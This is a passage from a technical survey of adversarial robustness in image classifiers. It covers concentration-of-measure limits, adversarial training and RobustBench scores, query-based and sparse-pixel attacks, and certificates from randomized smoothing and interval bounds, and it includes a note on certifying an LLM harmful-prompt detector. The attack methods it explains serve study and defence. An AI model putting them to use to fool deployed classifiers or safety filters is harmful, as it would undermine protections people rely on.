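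Pal and colleagues object that the error-region analysis seems too pessimistic, because people make mistakes on handwritten digits yet cope well with small changes. The searches support this objection, since they turned up regions in MNIST and CIFAR-10 that hold 1% or 5% of the data and barely expand.

The newest measurements concern localization. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tested photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and pictures made by ten image generators, at several sizes. For each class, the paper fitted the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that held all the pictures, then calculated the rate a at which e^(−an) equals the box's volume.

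| Pictures | Average rate a, 32 × 32 | Average rate a, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| AI-generated pictures | 1.28 | 2.70 |

A rate of 0.80 at 32 × 32 means a volume below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the rate rises with image size, so Shafahi and colleagues' bound guarantees nothing at realistic attack sizes. The exact rates are doubtful, however, because the calculation needs more pictures than dimensions, and the researchers reached that number by making dozens of altered copies of each original. Such copies don't represent a class as well as new photographs would.

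In the same study, attacks still got easier as pictures grew. The study covered 192 networks, some adversarially trained, on pictures from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change per colour value needed for 90% attack success fell about sixfold on food pictures and more than twentyfold on AI-generated ones. The total Euclidean change on food pictures rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, but it was spread over 39 times as many colour values at 400 × 400 as at 64 × 64. Nobody knows how much of this trend comes from the data and how much from the design of the networks.

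### Hamming distance

The searches used the maximum norm or Euclidean distance, but the efficient attack works in Hamming distance. The search results don't carry over to Hamming distance, because an attacker allowed to change one pixel defeats the dark-pixel classifier on every picture.

Pal and colleagues' 2024 paper uses Hamming distance. Its classifier stores a collection of labeled boxes, measures how far a picture is from each box by counting the pixels outside the box's range, and gives the picture the label of the nearest box. If the nearest box with a different label is m pixels farther away, no change to fewer than m/2 pixels can alter the answer. On MNIST, half of the test digits kept a correct, certified label under any change to 13 pixels, compared with 12 for the best earlier method. On Fashion-MNIST, the numbers were 22 and 16 pixels. Pal and colleagues found such boxes harder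 to train on more complicated pictures.

These certificates don't test whether digits are concentrated, because even if all 784 pixels were independent, Talagrand's inequality would guarantee an attacker nothing useful at 13 changes. A test would have to allow more changes, enough for the inequality to give a useful guarantee.

A rough calculation suggests that photographs would not behave like independent pixels there either. Suppose the average brightness of photographs is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 at any resolution, and a classifier errs on the darkest 1%. If the pixels of a 224 × 224 colour picture were independent, the theorem for independent coordinates would imply that an attacker could raise this error to 99% with 1,177 changes. But each change lowers the average brightness by at most 1/150,528, so 1,177 changes lower it by less than 0.008, which raises the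 error only to about 1.2%. With independent pixels, average brightness would hardly vary between pictures, so the darkest 1% would be easy to reach.

Many pixels in a photograph get darker or lighter together, so an attacker who can change only a few pixels cannot reach some error regions. Trained networks' errors don't have to lie in those regions, so the networks' robustness depends on where training puts their errors.

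## Adversarial training on image benchmarks

In adversarial training, the defender attacks a network while it learns, to move its errors away from the data. At each step, the defender searches for the change to a training picture that most fools the current network, then trains the network on the altered picture with its original label. This is the most widely studied defence for image classifiers, and it has roughly halved the success of attacks on standard benchmarks since 2017. On small colour photographs, attackers still defeat the most robust network known about a quarter of the time.

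### Training on the worst nearby picture

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the method as one optimization problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, c(x)) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, δ is a change within the budget, and L is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the label c(x). The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training.

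The formula uses c(x), the label of the original picture, so adversarial training reduces the corrupted-instance risk, not the error-region risk that the theorems use.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient steps:

1. Start from a random picture within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would hurt the network more.
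3. Move every colour value by a small fixed amount in the harmful direction.
4. Pull back any value that has moved farther from the original than the budget allows, and repeat from step 2.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attack took seven steps of 2/255 each and could change each colour value by at most 8/255. The training then updated the classifier's weights on the resulting picture.

If the true inner maximum, the highest loss that any change within the budget can cause, were small for every picture, no attack within that budget could succeed. But the gradient steps may miss it. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The searches ended at different altered pictures with nearly the same loss. The researchers concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better, though isolated pictures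 with higher loss might exist.

The search used in training has to be reasonably strong. A network trained with a single large gradient step learned to handle the narrow set of pictures that step produces, but had no resistance to the longer search. Network size also matters. Small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every picture to the same class.

### Robust accuracy since 2017

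Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after an attack. Early papers each chose their own attack, often a weak one. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks: two improved versions of projected gradient descent, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They ran it on 49 published defences. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one of them, and more than 30 percentage points lower for eight.

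RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The table gives the history for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and only the last row is current.

| Year | Untouched pictures | Under attack | Attack | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 20 gradient steps | Mądry and colleagues' method |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% | AutoAttack | Extra unlabelled photographs |
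| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% | AutoAttack | Larger networks |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% | AutoAttack | Synthetic pictures, new architecture |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack | Better balance of network size and data |
| 2024, still the record | 93.6% | 75.3% | AutoAttack | Filtering inside the trained network |

A network trained in the usual way has almost no robustness. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small network trained this way had 94.4% accuracy on unaltered images. Gradient attacks reduced that to 4.9% at a budget of 2/255 and to zero at 4/255. The same design with adversarial training kept 49.1% accuracy at 8/255.

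ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, and RobustBench uses a smaller perturbation budget for it, 4/255. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) lists 47.4% accuracy under AutoAttack for one of the best networks at the time. By 2024 the record was 59.6%, and Amini and colleagues raised it to 62.1%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the same two records, 75.28% and 62.12%, still topped the leaderboard in July 2026, and that no entry was newer than 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports 76.4% for a CIFAR-10 network, but it used only a quarter of the test images and three of the four attacks. Scores measured that way run about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's, so the network may beat the 75.28% record slightly or not at all.

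Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The record-holding robust network on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary network. On ImageNet, the error rates are about 21% for the robust network and 9% for the ordinary one. Part of the difference comes from the choice of architecture. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

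### Why these scores are upper bounds

A failed attack doesn't prove that no successful change exists. Every score in the table is therefore an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, in the corrupted-instance sense, on those test images, and a stronger attack can lower the score but not raise it.

AutoAttack doesn't measure how far its result is from the worst case. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) compared it with a large pool of other attacks over a range of budgets. In the maximum norm, their own combinations of attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of 13 networks. The differences were small, and by their measure AutoAttack came within 2% of the whole pool's result on all 13. Known attacks therefore seem unlikely to lower the leaderboard scores by much, though an attack that nobody has invented yet could.

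The record deserves more caution than most entries. Amini and colleagues took a network that was already adversarially trained and added a filter before each activation function. If an internal signal is close to its average over the training set, the filter replaces it with that average. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can exploit them.

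Such a filter also blocks the gradient, because a small change to the signal no longer changes the output. Many defences that were later broken had looked strong because they blocked the gradient. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and designed an attack that takes the filter into account. On a small network, the filter raised accuracy under a 50-step gradient attack from 51.6% to 53.9%, and the adapted attack lowered it only to 53.6%, so most of the gain on that network was real. They didn't report results for the adapted attack on the network that holds the record.

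### One more classifier with errors

Adversarial training doesn't escape the theorems, because it produces one more hypothesis that errs on some untouched pictures.

Adversarial training slightly strengthens the existence theorem because it raises the classifier's initial error. If the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image were independent, Talagrand's inequality would guarantee 99% success with about 174 changed values against a classifier with 0.5% error, and with about 150 against one with 6.4% error.

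But RobustBench tests a different attack, one that may change every colour value slightly rather than a few values completely, and CIFAR-10 pixels are far from independent. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, concentration of measure makes at most about one point of additional risk unavoidable for a classifier with 5% error, while attacks add 18 points to the record network's error. The record is also well below the estimated ceiling of 82% robust accuracy, which can be reached only if mistakes fall on ambiguous pictures.

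The progress from 46% to 75% is therefore not evidence against the theorems, and the theorems don't explain why progress stopped at 75%. They would apply directly to adversarial training if someone tested it on data with independent coordinates and a Hamming budget of order √n.

The poisoning theorem does apply to photographs, and the min-max objective does not protect against an attacker who replaces some of the training examples before training starts.

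### Too few examples

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks far better on the pictures they trained on than on new ones. Amini and colleagues measured this gap in a leading CIFAR-10 network before adding their filter. A gradient attack reduced the network's accuracy from 99.4% to 94.7% on training pictures and from 93.3% to 73.5% on test pictures.

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues studied two overlapping Gaussian clusters in d dimensions in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). They proved that the number of examples needed for robust classification can grow roughly like √d, even when a single example is enough for ordinary accuracy.

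A case with d = 3,072 shows how this can happen. The centre of the positive class has a secret value of +1 or −1 in each coordinate, and the centre of the negative class has the opposite values. Each example is its class's centre plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3.7 in each coordinate. The learner reverses the signs of the negative examples and averages all the examples. It then uses the average as weights and classifies an input as positive if the weighted sum of its coordinates is positive.

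With one training example, this learner errs on fewer than one unmodified input in 1,000, because the noise in its weights mostly cancels out over 3,072 coordinates. But an attacker who can shift each coordinate by up to 0.5 can push each in the direction of its weight. The effects of these shifts add up instead of canceling, and the learner is wrong about 98% of the time. With ten training examples, the weights are much less noisy, and the learner errs on fewer than one input in 1,000 even under attack.

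More data has improved robustness on CIFAR-10. The 2019 improvement came from extra photographs, and later networks were trained on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images. This fits the theory, although photographs aren't Gaussian clusters and the theory gives no estimate of how many images a robust network would need.

### Hard to find, even with enough examples

Even with enough data, finding a robust classifier may take too long. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proves that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to identify one. Schmidt's √d counts as few in this sense, so the two results are compatible. But the procedure that finds the classifier may take exponential time.

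On each of two specially constructed tasks, an efficient learner can find a simple linear rule with good ordinary accuracy. A classifier that withstands large changes to the input also exists, but no efficient learner can find one that withstands even small changes. For the first task, the proof covers learners that use only estimated averages over the data, a class that includes many standard methods. For the second, the proof covers every efficient learner but relies on a cryptographic assumption.

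Here computational hardness helps the attacker instead of the defender, because robust classifiers are hard to find. Bubeck and colleagues suggest that this might explain adversarial examples in general. There is little evidence that it explains them for photographs, since the tasks studied are artificial and nobody has shown that CIFAR-10 resembles them.

### More computing power

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. They adversarially trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. For pictures of a given quality, the loss followed a formula of the form

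loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Growth in N and D shrinks the first two terms, but E stays.

According to the formula, earlier record-holding networks were too large and trained on too little data. Bartoldson and colleagues used it to plan a network with 79 million parameters, which beat the previous 267-million-parameter record holder by about one point using the same amount of compute. With more compute, they reached the 73.7% in the table.

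The long-range forecast is that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The best network in the study took a little over 10²¹. Because the forecast extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, it could easily be wrong about where accuracy levels off, and it assumes that the training method and type of network stay the same. The slow growth near the present record is better supported, so the next large improvement will probably have to come from a better method.

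### Pictures whose true label changes

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of the research team the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong, including those it had also misclassified without an attack. On average, the three recovered the original label for about 64% of the attacked pictures and were about 25 points more accurate on the untouched versions. If people would get all the other test pictures right, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be about 90%, close to the level at which the scaling formula flattens.

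That match may be a coincidence, because the study had only three participants and extrapolated very far. But the study does show that a change of 8/255 can alter what a small photograph depicts. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, so they account for about six points of the gap.

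About 280 of the invalid pictures were deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the people gave them the same new label. The network's answer on these pictures is arguably correct, but RobustBench counts it as a failure because it compares the answer with the original picture's label.

A network with perfect robust accuracy would have to give all 280 their original labels, although most people see something else. Those answers would be invariance errors, in which the true label changes but the classifier's answer doesn't, as with the digits that Tramèr and colleagues redrew. The benchmark counts invariance errors as correct answers, so they can't explain the missing 25 points and are an additional weakness that robust accuracy doesn't measure.

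The min-max objective can favour classifiers that keep the same answer when an attacker changes an input's true class. In the earlier one-dimensional task, inputs from 0 upwards are positive and the rest are negative. Suppose that no data lie between −0.5 and 0, and that the budget is 0.2. The perfect classifier, with its boundary at 0, does badly on the training objective because the inner search can move any input between 0 and 0.2 across the boundary. A classifier with its boundary at −0.25 gets a perfect score, but it wrongly answers "positive" after an attacker moves an input from 0.1 to −0.1.

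### Attackers who can only send queries

Unlike the projected gradient search, which needs the network's weights, Square Attack, published by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues in 2020, needs only the network's output scores. It changes the colours in a randomly placed square by the maximum amount allowed, submits the picture, and keeps the change if the score of the correct label has fallen relative to the others. Then it tries another square, and the squares get smaller as the search goes on.

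Square Attack and the attack in the theorems both treat the classifier as a black box but have little else in common. The comparison uses MUCIO, the more efficient version of the theorems' attack.

| | Square Attack | MUCIO |
|---|---|---|
| Needs from the classifier | Output scores | Labels only |
| Other needs | Label of the original picture | True labels of new pictures, and a sampler |
| Queries per picture | A few thousand | More than 10²⁰ with the proof's settings |
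| Change to the picture | Every colour value, slightly | About √n coordinates, by any amount |
| Finds | A picture that no longer gets its original label | A picture that the classifier gets wrong |
| Guarantee | None | Nearly always succeeds if the premises hold |

Adversarial training reduces the damage from Square Attack but doesn't prevent it. Amini and colleagues' small adversarially trained network classified 84.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, 57.4% under Square Attack and 49.1% under gradient attacks. Hiding the weights preserved about 8 of the 35 percentage points of accuracy that gradient attacks removed. Square Attack may miss changes that would fool the network, so 57.4% is an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

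The success of attacks through a substitute model, like the one by Papernot and colleagues, depends heavily on how the attacker trains the substitute. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained 2017 network on pictures altered to fool a copy of it. When the copy had trained only on ordinary pictures, the network's accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.3% to 86.0% or slightly below. When the copy had also gone through adversarial training, accuracy fell to 64.2%. An attacker with the network's weights could reduce it to 45.8%.

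### Changes that the training left out

The protection from adversarial training fades quickly as perturbations grow beyond the size used in training. Gradient attacks reduced the small network of Amini and colleagues to 49.1% accuracy at 8/255, 28.1% at 12/255 and 12.0% at 16/255. No defence can work against an attacker who may change each colour value by half of its full range, because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, that attacker can turn any picture a uniform grey.

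Some protection carries over to changes measured by other distances. The small network trained only on maximum-norm changes, but it kept 60.0% accuracy against Euclidean changes of about 0.5. The record for Euclidean changes of that size is 87.3%, which Amini and colleagues reached with a much larger network trained on Euclidean changes.

Ranking networks at one budget in one norm can mislead. When Scionis and colleagues varied the Euclidean budget, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from the maximum-norm leaderboard in several norms and found failures that the leaderboard doesn't show.

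RobustBench has no ranking for Hamming distance, which the theorems use. Maximum-norm training does little to prepare a network for an attacker who repaints a few pixels, because the inner search never changes a pixel by more than 8/255. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) attacks such networks by changing at most 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture. If whole pixels were independent, an attacker would need about 87 changes for the existence theorem to guarantee 99% success against a classifier with the record network's initial error. The 20-pixel limit is therefore well below the budget at which the theorem would guarantee the attacker anything.

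Defenders can add changes to a few pixels to the inner search, and some have trained networks against changes to as many as 120 pixels. Others have trained a single network against three norms at once. In each case, the defender must choose before training which changes to include.

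## Randomized smoothing and its certificates

A certificate covers every change to the input up to a set size, unlike a test against known attacks. For large image classifiers, most certificates come from randomized smoothing, which takes a vote among the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the image. Other groups had proved weaker guarantees for this method before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the exact one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

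### A vote among noisy copies

Take any base classifier f, such as an ordinary neural network. Make noisy copies of a picture x by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. The smoothed classifier g gives x the label that f gives most often to such copies. Cohen and colleagues certify a prediction as follows:

1. Make 100 noisy copies, run f on each, and note the most common label, A.
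2. Make 100,000 fresh copies and count how many f labels A.
3. From that count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that f labels a noisy copy A. The bound is wrong at most once in 1,000 times.
4. If p is above one half, certify that g answers A everywhere within the Euclidean distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius R is about 1.16. A Euclidean change of 1 is enough to move one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or to shift 1,000 values by 8/255 each. The noise added to a 224 × 224 colour picture has a typical length of 194, about 170 times the certified radius.

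The formula comes from asking which base classifier would be worst for the defender. If an attacker moves x by some distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Of all the classifiers that label 99% of the original cloud A, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. To leave 99% of the copies on A's side, that boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from x, which is 1.16. After the move, A still gets a share

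Φ(2.33 − r/σ)

of the votes. This is 91% at a distance of 0.5, 63% at a distance of 1, and exactly half at 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about f than its vote shares.

The certificate holds whether the attacker sees only labels or has the weights, the training data and unlimited computing time, because the certified radius contains no adversarial examples.

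Sampling limits the certified radius to 3.8σ, because the lower bound p is only about 0.99993 even if f labels all 100,000 copies A. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Prediction usually needs only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the program abstains if the vote is too close. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie and force the program to abstain.

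### One formula for the certificate and the barrier

The smoothed classifier is still a fixed function that errs on some inputs, so the existence theorem applies to it wherever the data are concentrated. The two results are easiest to compare when the inputs themselves are standard Gaussian, with n independent coordinates of standard deviation 1. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the result behind the half-space search of Prescott and colleagues, a classifier with 1% error then has an adversarial risk of at least

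Φ(−2.33 + r)

against Euclidean changes of up to r.

| Budget r | Adversarial risk, at least | Certified accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 96.6% |
| 1 | 9% | 91% |
| 2.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 4.65 | 99% | 1% |

A typical input has length √n, or 28 when n is 784, so even a budget of 4.65 is a fairly small change.

The last column counts inputs with a correct prediction and a certificate of radius r, assuming that the true label stays constant within r of each input. These inputs have no errors within r, so they lie outside the expanded error region. By the theorem, at most 91% of inputs can lie outside that region at a radius of 1. Smoothing can provide certificates of that size without breaking any premise of the theorem, because it works at budgets where the theorem still allows most inputs to be safe.

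A classifier with a flat boundary can reach the cap. Suppose every input is truly "positive", and f answers "negative" when the first coordinate is below −2.33, which happens for 1% of inputs. Cohen and colleagues showed that smoothing leaves a flat boundary in place and that the certified radius is then exactly the distance to it. Apart from sampling error, the share of inputs with a correct prediction and a certified radius of at least r is Φ(2.33 − r), the figure in the last column.

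The certificate and the barrier use the same mathematics. If 1% of a picture's noisy copies get a different label, at most Φ(−2.33 + r/σ) of them do after an attacker moves the picture by r. In the barrier, if 1% of all inputs are errors, at least Φ(−2.33 + r) of them lie within r of an error. Among regions that hold the same share of a Gaussian cloud, a half-space gains the most when the cloud moves straight toward it and the least when the region expands in every direction. A flat boundary is therefore the worst case for the certificate and the best case for a defender facing the barrier.

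The barrier applies even to the noisy copies of a single picture, because their noise is Gaussian and independent in every coordinate. If f mislabels 1% of the copies, 99% of them lie within 4.65σ (about 2.3 here) of a point that f gets wrong. An attacker who could alter each copy after seeing its noise could nearly always cause an error with a change of that size. With smoothing, the attacker must choose one change before the noise is drawn, and that change has to work on most of the copies.

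For balanced classes, a stricter cap applies even to a perfect classifier. Suppose g assigns each of two labels to half of the Gaussian inputs. For each half, at least 84% of inputs lie in it or within distance 1 of it, so at most 16% lie farther away, inside the other half. Across both halves, at most 32% of inputs can have a certificate of radius 1.

Results on photographs can exceed this cap. If colour values were independent Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of 0.25, at most 5% of inputs in a balanced two-class task could have a certificate of radius 0.5. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at that radius in a task with 1,000 classes. That fits the earlier measurements, which found little concentration in image data.

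### Certified but wrong

A certificate guarantees that the prediction doesn't change, which is useful only if the prediction was right. If f classifies 99% of the noisy copies of a cat image as "dog", then g predicts "dog" with a certified radius of 1.16. No change within that distance can correct the prediction, so if every image in that ball still looks like a cat, the whole ball belongs to the error region.

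Researchers therefore count a wrong prediction as a failure, however large its certificate. Cohen and colleagues followed this rule in their ImageNet results and chose the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | Noise level σ | Accuracy on untouched pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

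In the first row, the smoothed classifier labels 67 of every 100 photographs correctly, compared with about 76 for an unprotected network of the same design. Of those 67, 49 have a certificate of at least 0.5. The other 33 photographs in each 100 count as failures, although some of them probably have certificates too.

A correct prediction can also become wrong within its certified radius if the input's true label changes while the prediction stays the same. This happened with digits that Tramèr and colleagues redrew by hand. Under the error-region definition, an attack succeeds when the classifier mislabels the altered input, so the certificate guaranteed that these attacks would succeed.

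### Removing the noise first

The accuracies in that table are low partly because f has to recognise very noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues trained f on such pictures, but much of the detail is lost in the noise. Later systems first pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and then give the result to an ordinary classifier. The guarantee assumes nothing about f, so the denoiser and the classifier together can serve as f. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method to certify 71% of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5.

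Later work has mostly built on that system. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that, on CIFAR-10, methods without a denoiser lose certified accuracy faster than methods with one as the radius grows. A 2019 method that combines smoothing with adversarial training still had the best results in the paper's comparison at radii below 0.5.

Using one noise level for every image forces a compromise, because heavier noise allows larger certified radii but reduces accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level by image. Its ImageNet system uses a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, and it draws 10,000 noisy copies of each image to certify it.

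### Certificates for repainted pixels

The efficient attack of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody completely changes a limited number of pixels, and a Euclidean certificate protects poorly against that. A certified radius of 1.16 covers changing one greyscale pixel from black to white, but changing two moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.41, which is outside the radius.

To certify against changes in Hamming distance, Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide pixels instead of adding noise. For each vote they keep k randomly chosen pixels and mark all the others as missing. An attacker who has changed m of the n pixels can influence a vote only if at least one of them is among the k that remain. The probability of that is

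Δ = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of n. If f gives label A with probability p, and p − Δ is above one half, then no change to m pixels can take away A's majority.

On MNIST, basing each vote on 45 of the 784 pixels worked best. Changing eight pixels can then affect 38% of the votes, so a certificate for eight pixels requires the winning class to get more than 88% of them. The vote classified 96.7% of the digits correctly, and at least half of the digits were classified correctly with a certificate for eight pixels. With 45 pixels per vote, no digit could have a certificate for more than 11 changed pixels, even if the vote were unanimous.

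Later methods raised these numbers. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) keeps the random hiding and tightens the analysis. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, divide the pixels into separate sets and train one voter on each, much as partition defences against poisoning divide the training examples. A changed pixel affects only one voter, whether the attacker changes it in the test picture, the training pictures or both. The method uses no randomness, so its certificate is a proof with no failure rate, and it takes up to 3,000 times less computing than random hiding. The newest entry in the table is Pal and colleagues' nearest-box classifier.

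| Method | Median certificate, MNIST | Median certificate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random hiding, 2019 | 8 pixels | 7 pixels |
| Random hiding, tighter analysis | 10 | 10 |
| Separate sets of pixels | 12 | 13 |
| Nearest box | 13 | none reported |

On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi's median certificate covered changes to 16 of an image's 50,176 pixels. That median includes the 39% of photographs that the smoothed classifier misclassified. Among those it classified correctly, the median was 33 pixels.

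All of these certificates are well below the 85 pixels at which the existence theorem would guarantee an attacker 99% success on digits, if their pixels were independent. Voting methods are unlikely to close that gap. With random hiding, certifying 85 pixels would limit each vote to at most six pixels, and f would have to give the same label on 99.9% of such samples. When Levine and Feizi kept five pixels, the vote classified only 32% of digits correctly. With separate sets of pixels, certifying 85 requires a lead of 170 votes, and therefore at least 170 voters, with fewer than five pixels each on average.

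A certificate that large wouldn't even be desirable for digits, since 20 repainted pixels can be enough to turn a 3 into a 5.

Practical attacks on the digits need to change more pixels than the certificates cover. Levine and Feizi ran a black-box attack on 275 digits, and it had to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat their vote or make it abstain. In published results, the same attack needed a median of 9 for an unprotected network and 4 for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained one. Training against small changes to every pixel apparently made that network more vulnerable to large changes to a few pixels.

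The same approach works for text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) smooths a GPT-4o-based detector of harmful prompts and certifies it against an average of 2.02 changes anywhere in the prompt.

### The maximum norm in high dimension

If an attacker changes all d colour values by ε, the Euclidean length of the change is ε√d, so a Euclidean radius R certifies maximum-norm changes of up to R/√d. The radius of 1.16 becomes 5.3/255 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 colour values, and 0.8/255 for a 224 × 224 picture, which has 150,528 values.

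RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 corresponds to a Euclidean radius of 6.1. With 100,000 noisy copies of an image, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Certifying a radius of 6.1 would therefore require σ to be at least 1.6, which is more than the full range from black (0) to white (1).

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other distances, but two groups showed in 2020 that changing the noise can't help much for the maximum norm. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied noise drawn independently from the same distribution, with standard deviation σ, for each of an image's d colour values. Their proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of these values. An attacker who shifts each value by ε shifts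 the sum by εd, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d because most of it cancels out. The attack therefore succeeds once ε is around σ/√d.

Under Kumar and colleagues' bound, no noise of this kind can certify a change larger than 2.3/255 for a 224 × 224 image with p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5. That limit is about three times what Gaussian noise achieves. Noise spread uniformly over an interval does worse, because the largest change it can certify shrinks as 1/d instead of 1/√d.

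*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the requirement that the noise be independent. It proves that if a noise distribution certifies a fixed maximum-norm change for every possible base classifier, its variance in nearly all colour values must grow in proportion to d. To certify a change of 8/255 to a 224 × 224 picture whenever the top label leads the next by more than half of the votes, the noise must have an average variance corresponding to a standard deviation of at least 0.6. This minimum is loose, and Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 18.

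How much this matters for photographs depends on how much more noise they tolerate as their resolution rises. If the noise variance is proportional to d, its standard deviation σ is proportional to the picture's width. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger versions of a picture tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 picture gives a 56 × 56 picture and cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter, so σ could be four times as large in the larger picture for the same visible result. The certified change per colour value would then stay about the same, provided that the classifier doesn't need the fine detail. The theorems rule out a certificate that holds for every base classifier without such an increase in noise.

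Better choices of noise have brought modest gains. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) finds which shape of noise distribution suits each distance measure. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates maximum-norm certificates but still describes the radii as inherently small.

### Following the bounds through the network

Interval bound propagation is another way to get certificates for small maximum-norm changes. It examines the inside of the network instead of adding noise. It starts with the range of values that the attacker can give each pixel, then calculates the range of every signal in the network, one layer at a time. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, its output is between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score for the predicted label is above the highest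 possible score for every other label, no attack within the budget can change the prediction.

The ranges are often too wide because the method does not track how signals depend on each other. If two units both copy a, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width builds up over many layers. Exact verification avoids it by splitting the problem into cases, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

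Defenders therefore train networks that are easy to verify. The loss used in adversarial training may underestimate the true worst case. Certified training also lowers the loss calculated from the intervals, which can only overestimate it. Surprisingly, tighter bounds have produced worse networks than plain intervals, apparently because they make the optimization harder.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, combines both kinds of loss and trains the network to imitate the internal signals of an adversarially trained network. The table gives averages over six training runs. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

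| Data | Budget per colour value | Untouched pictures | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
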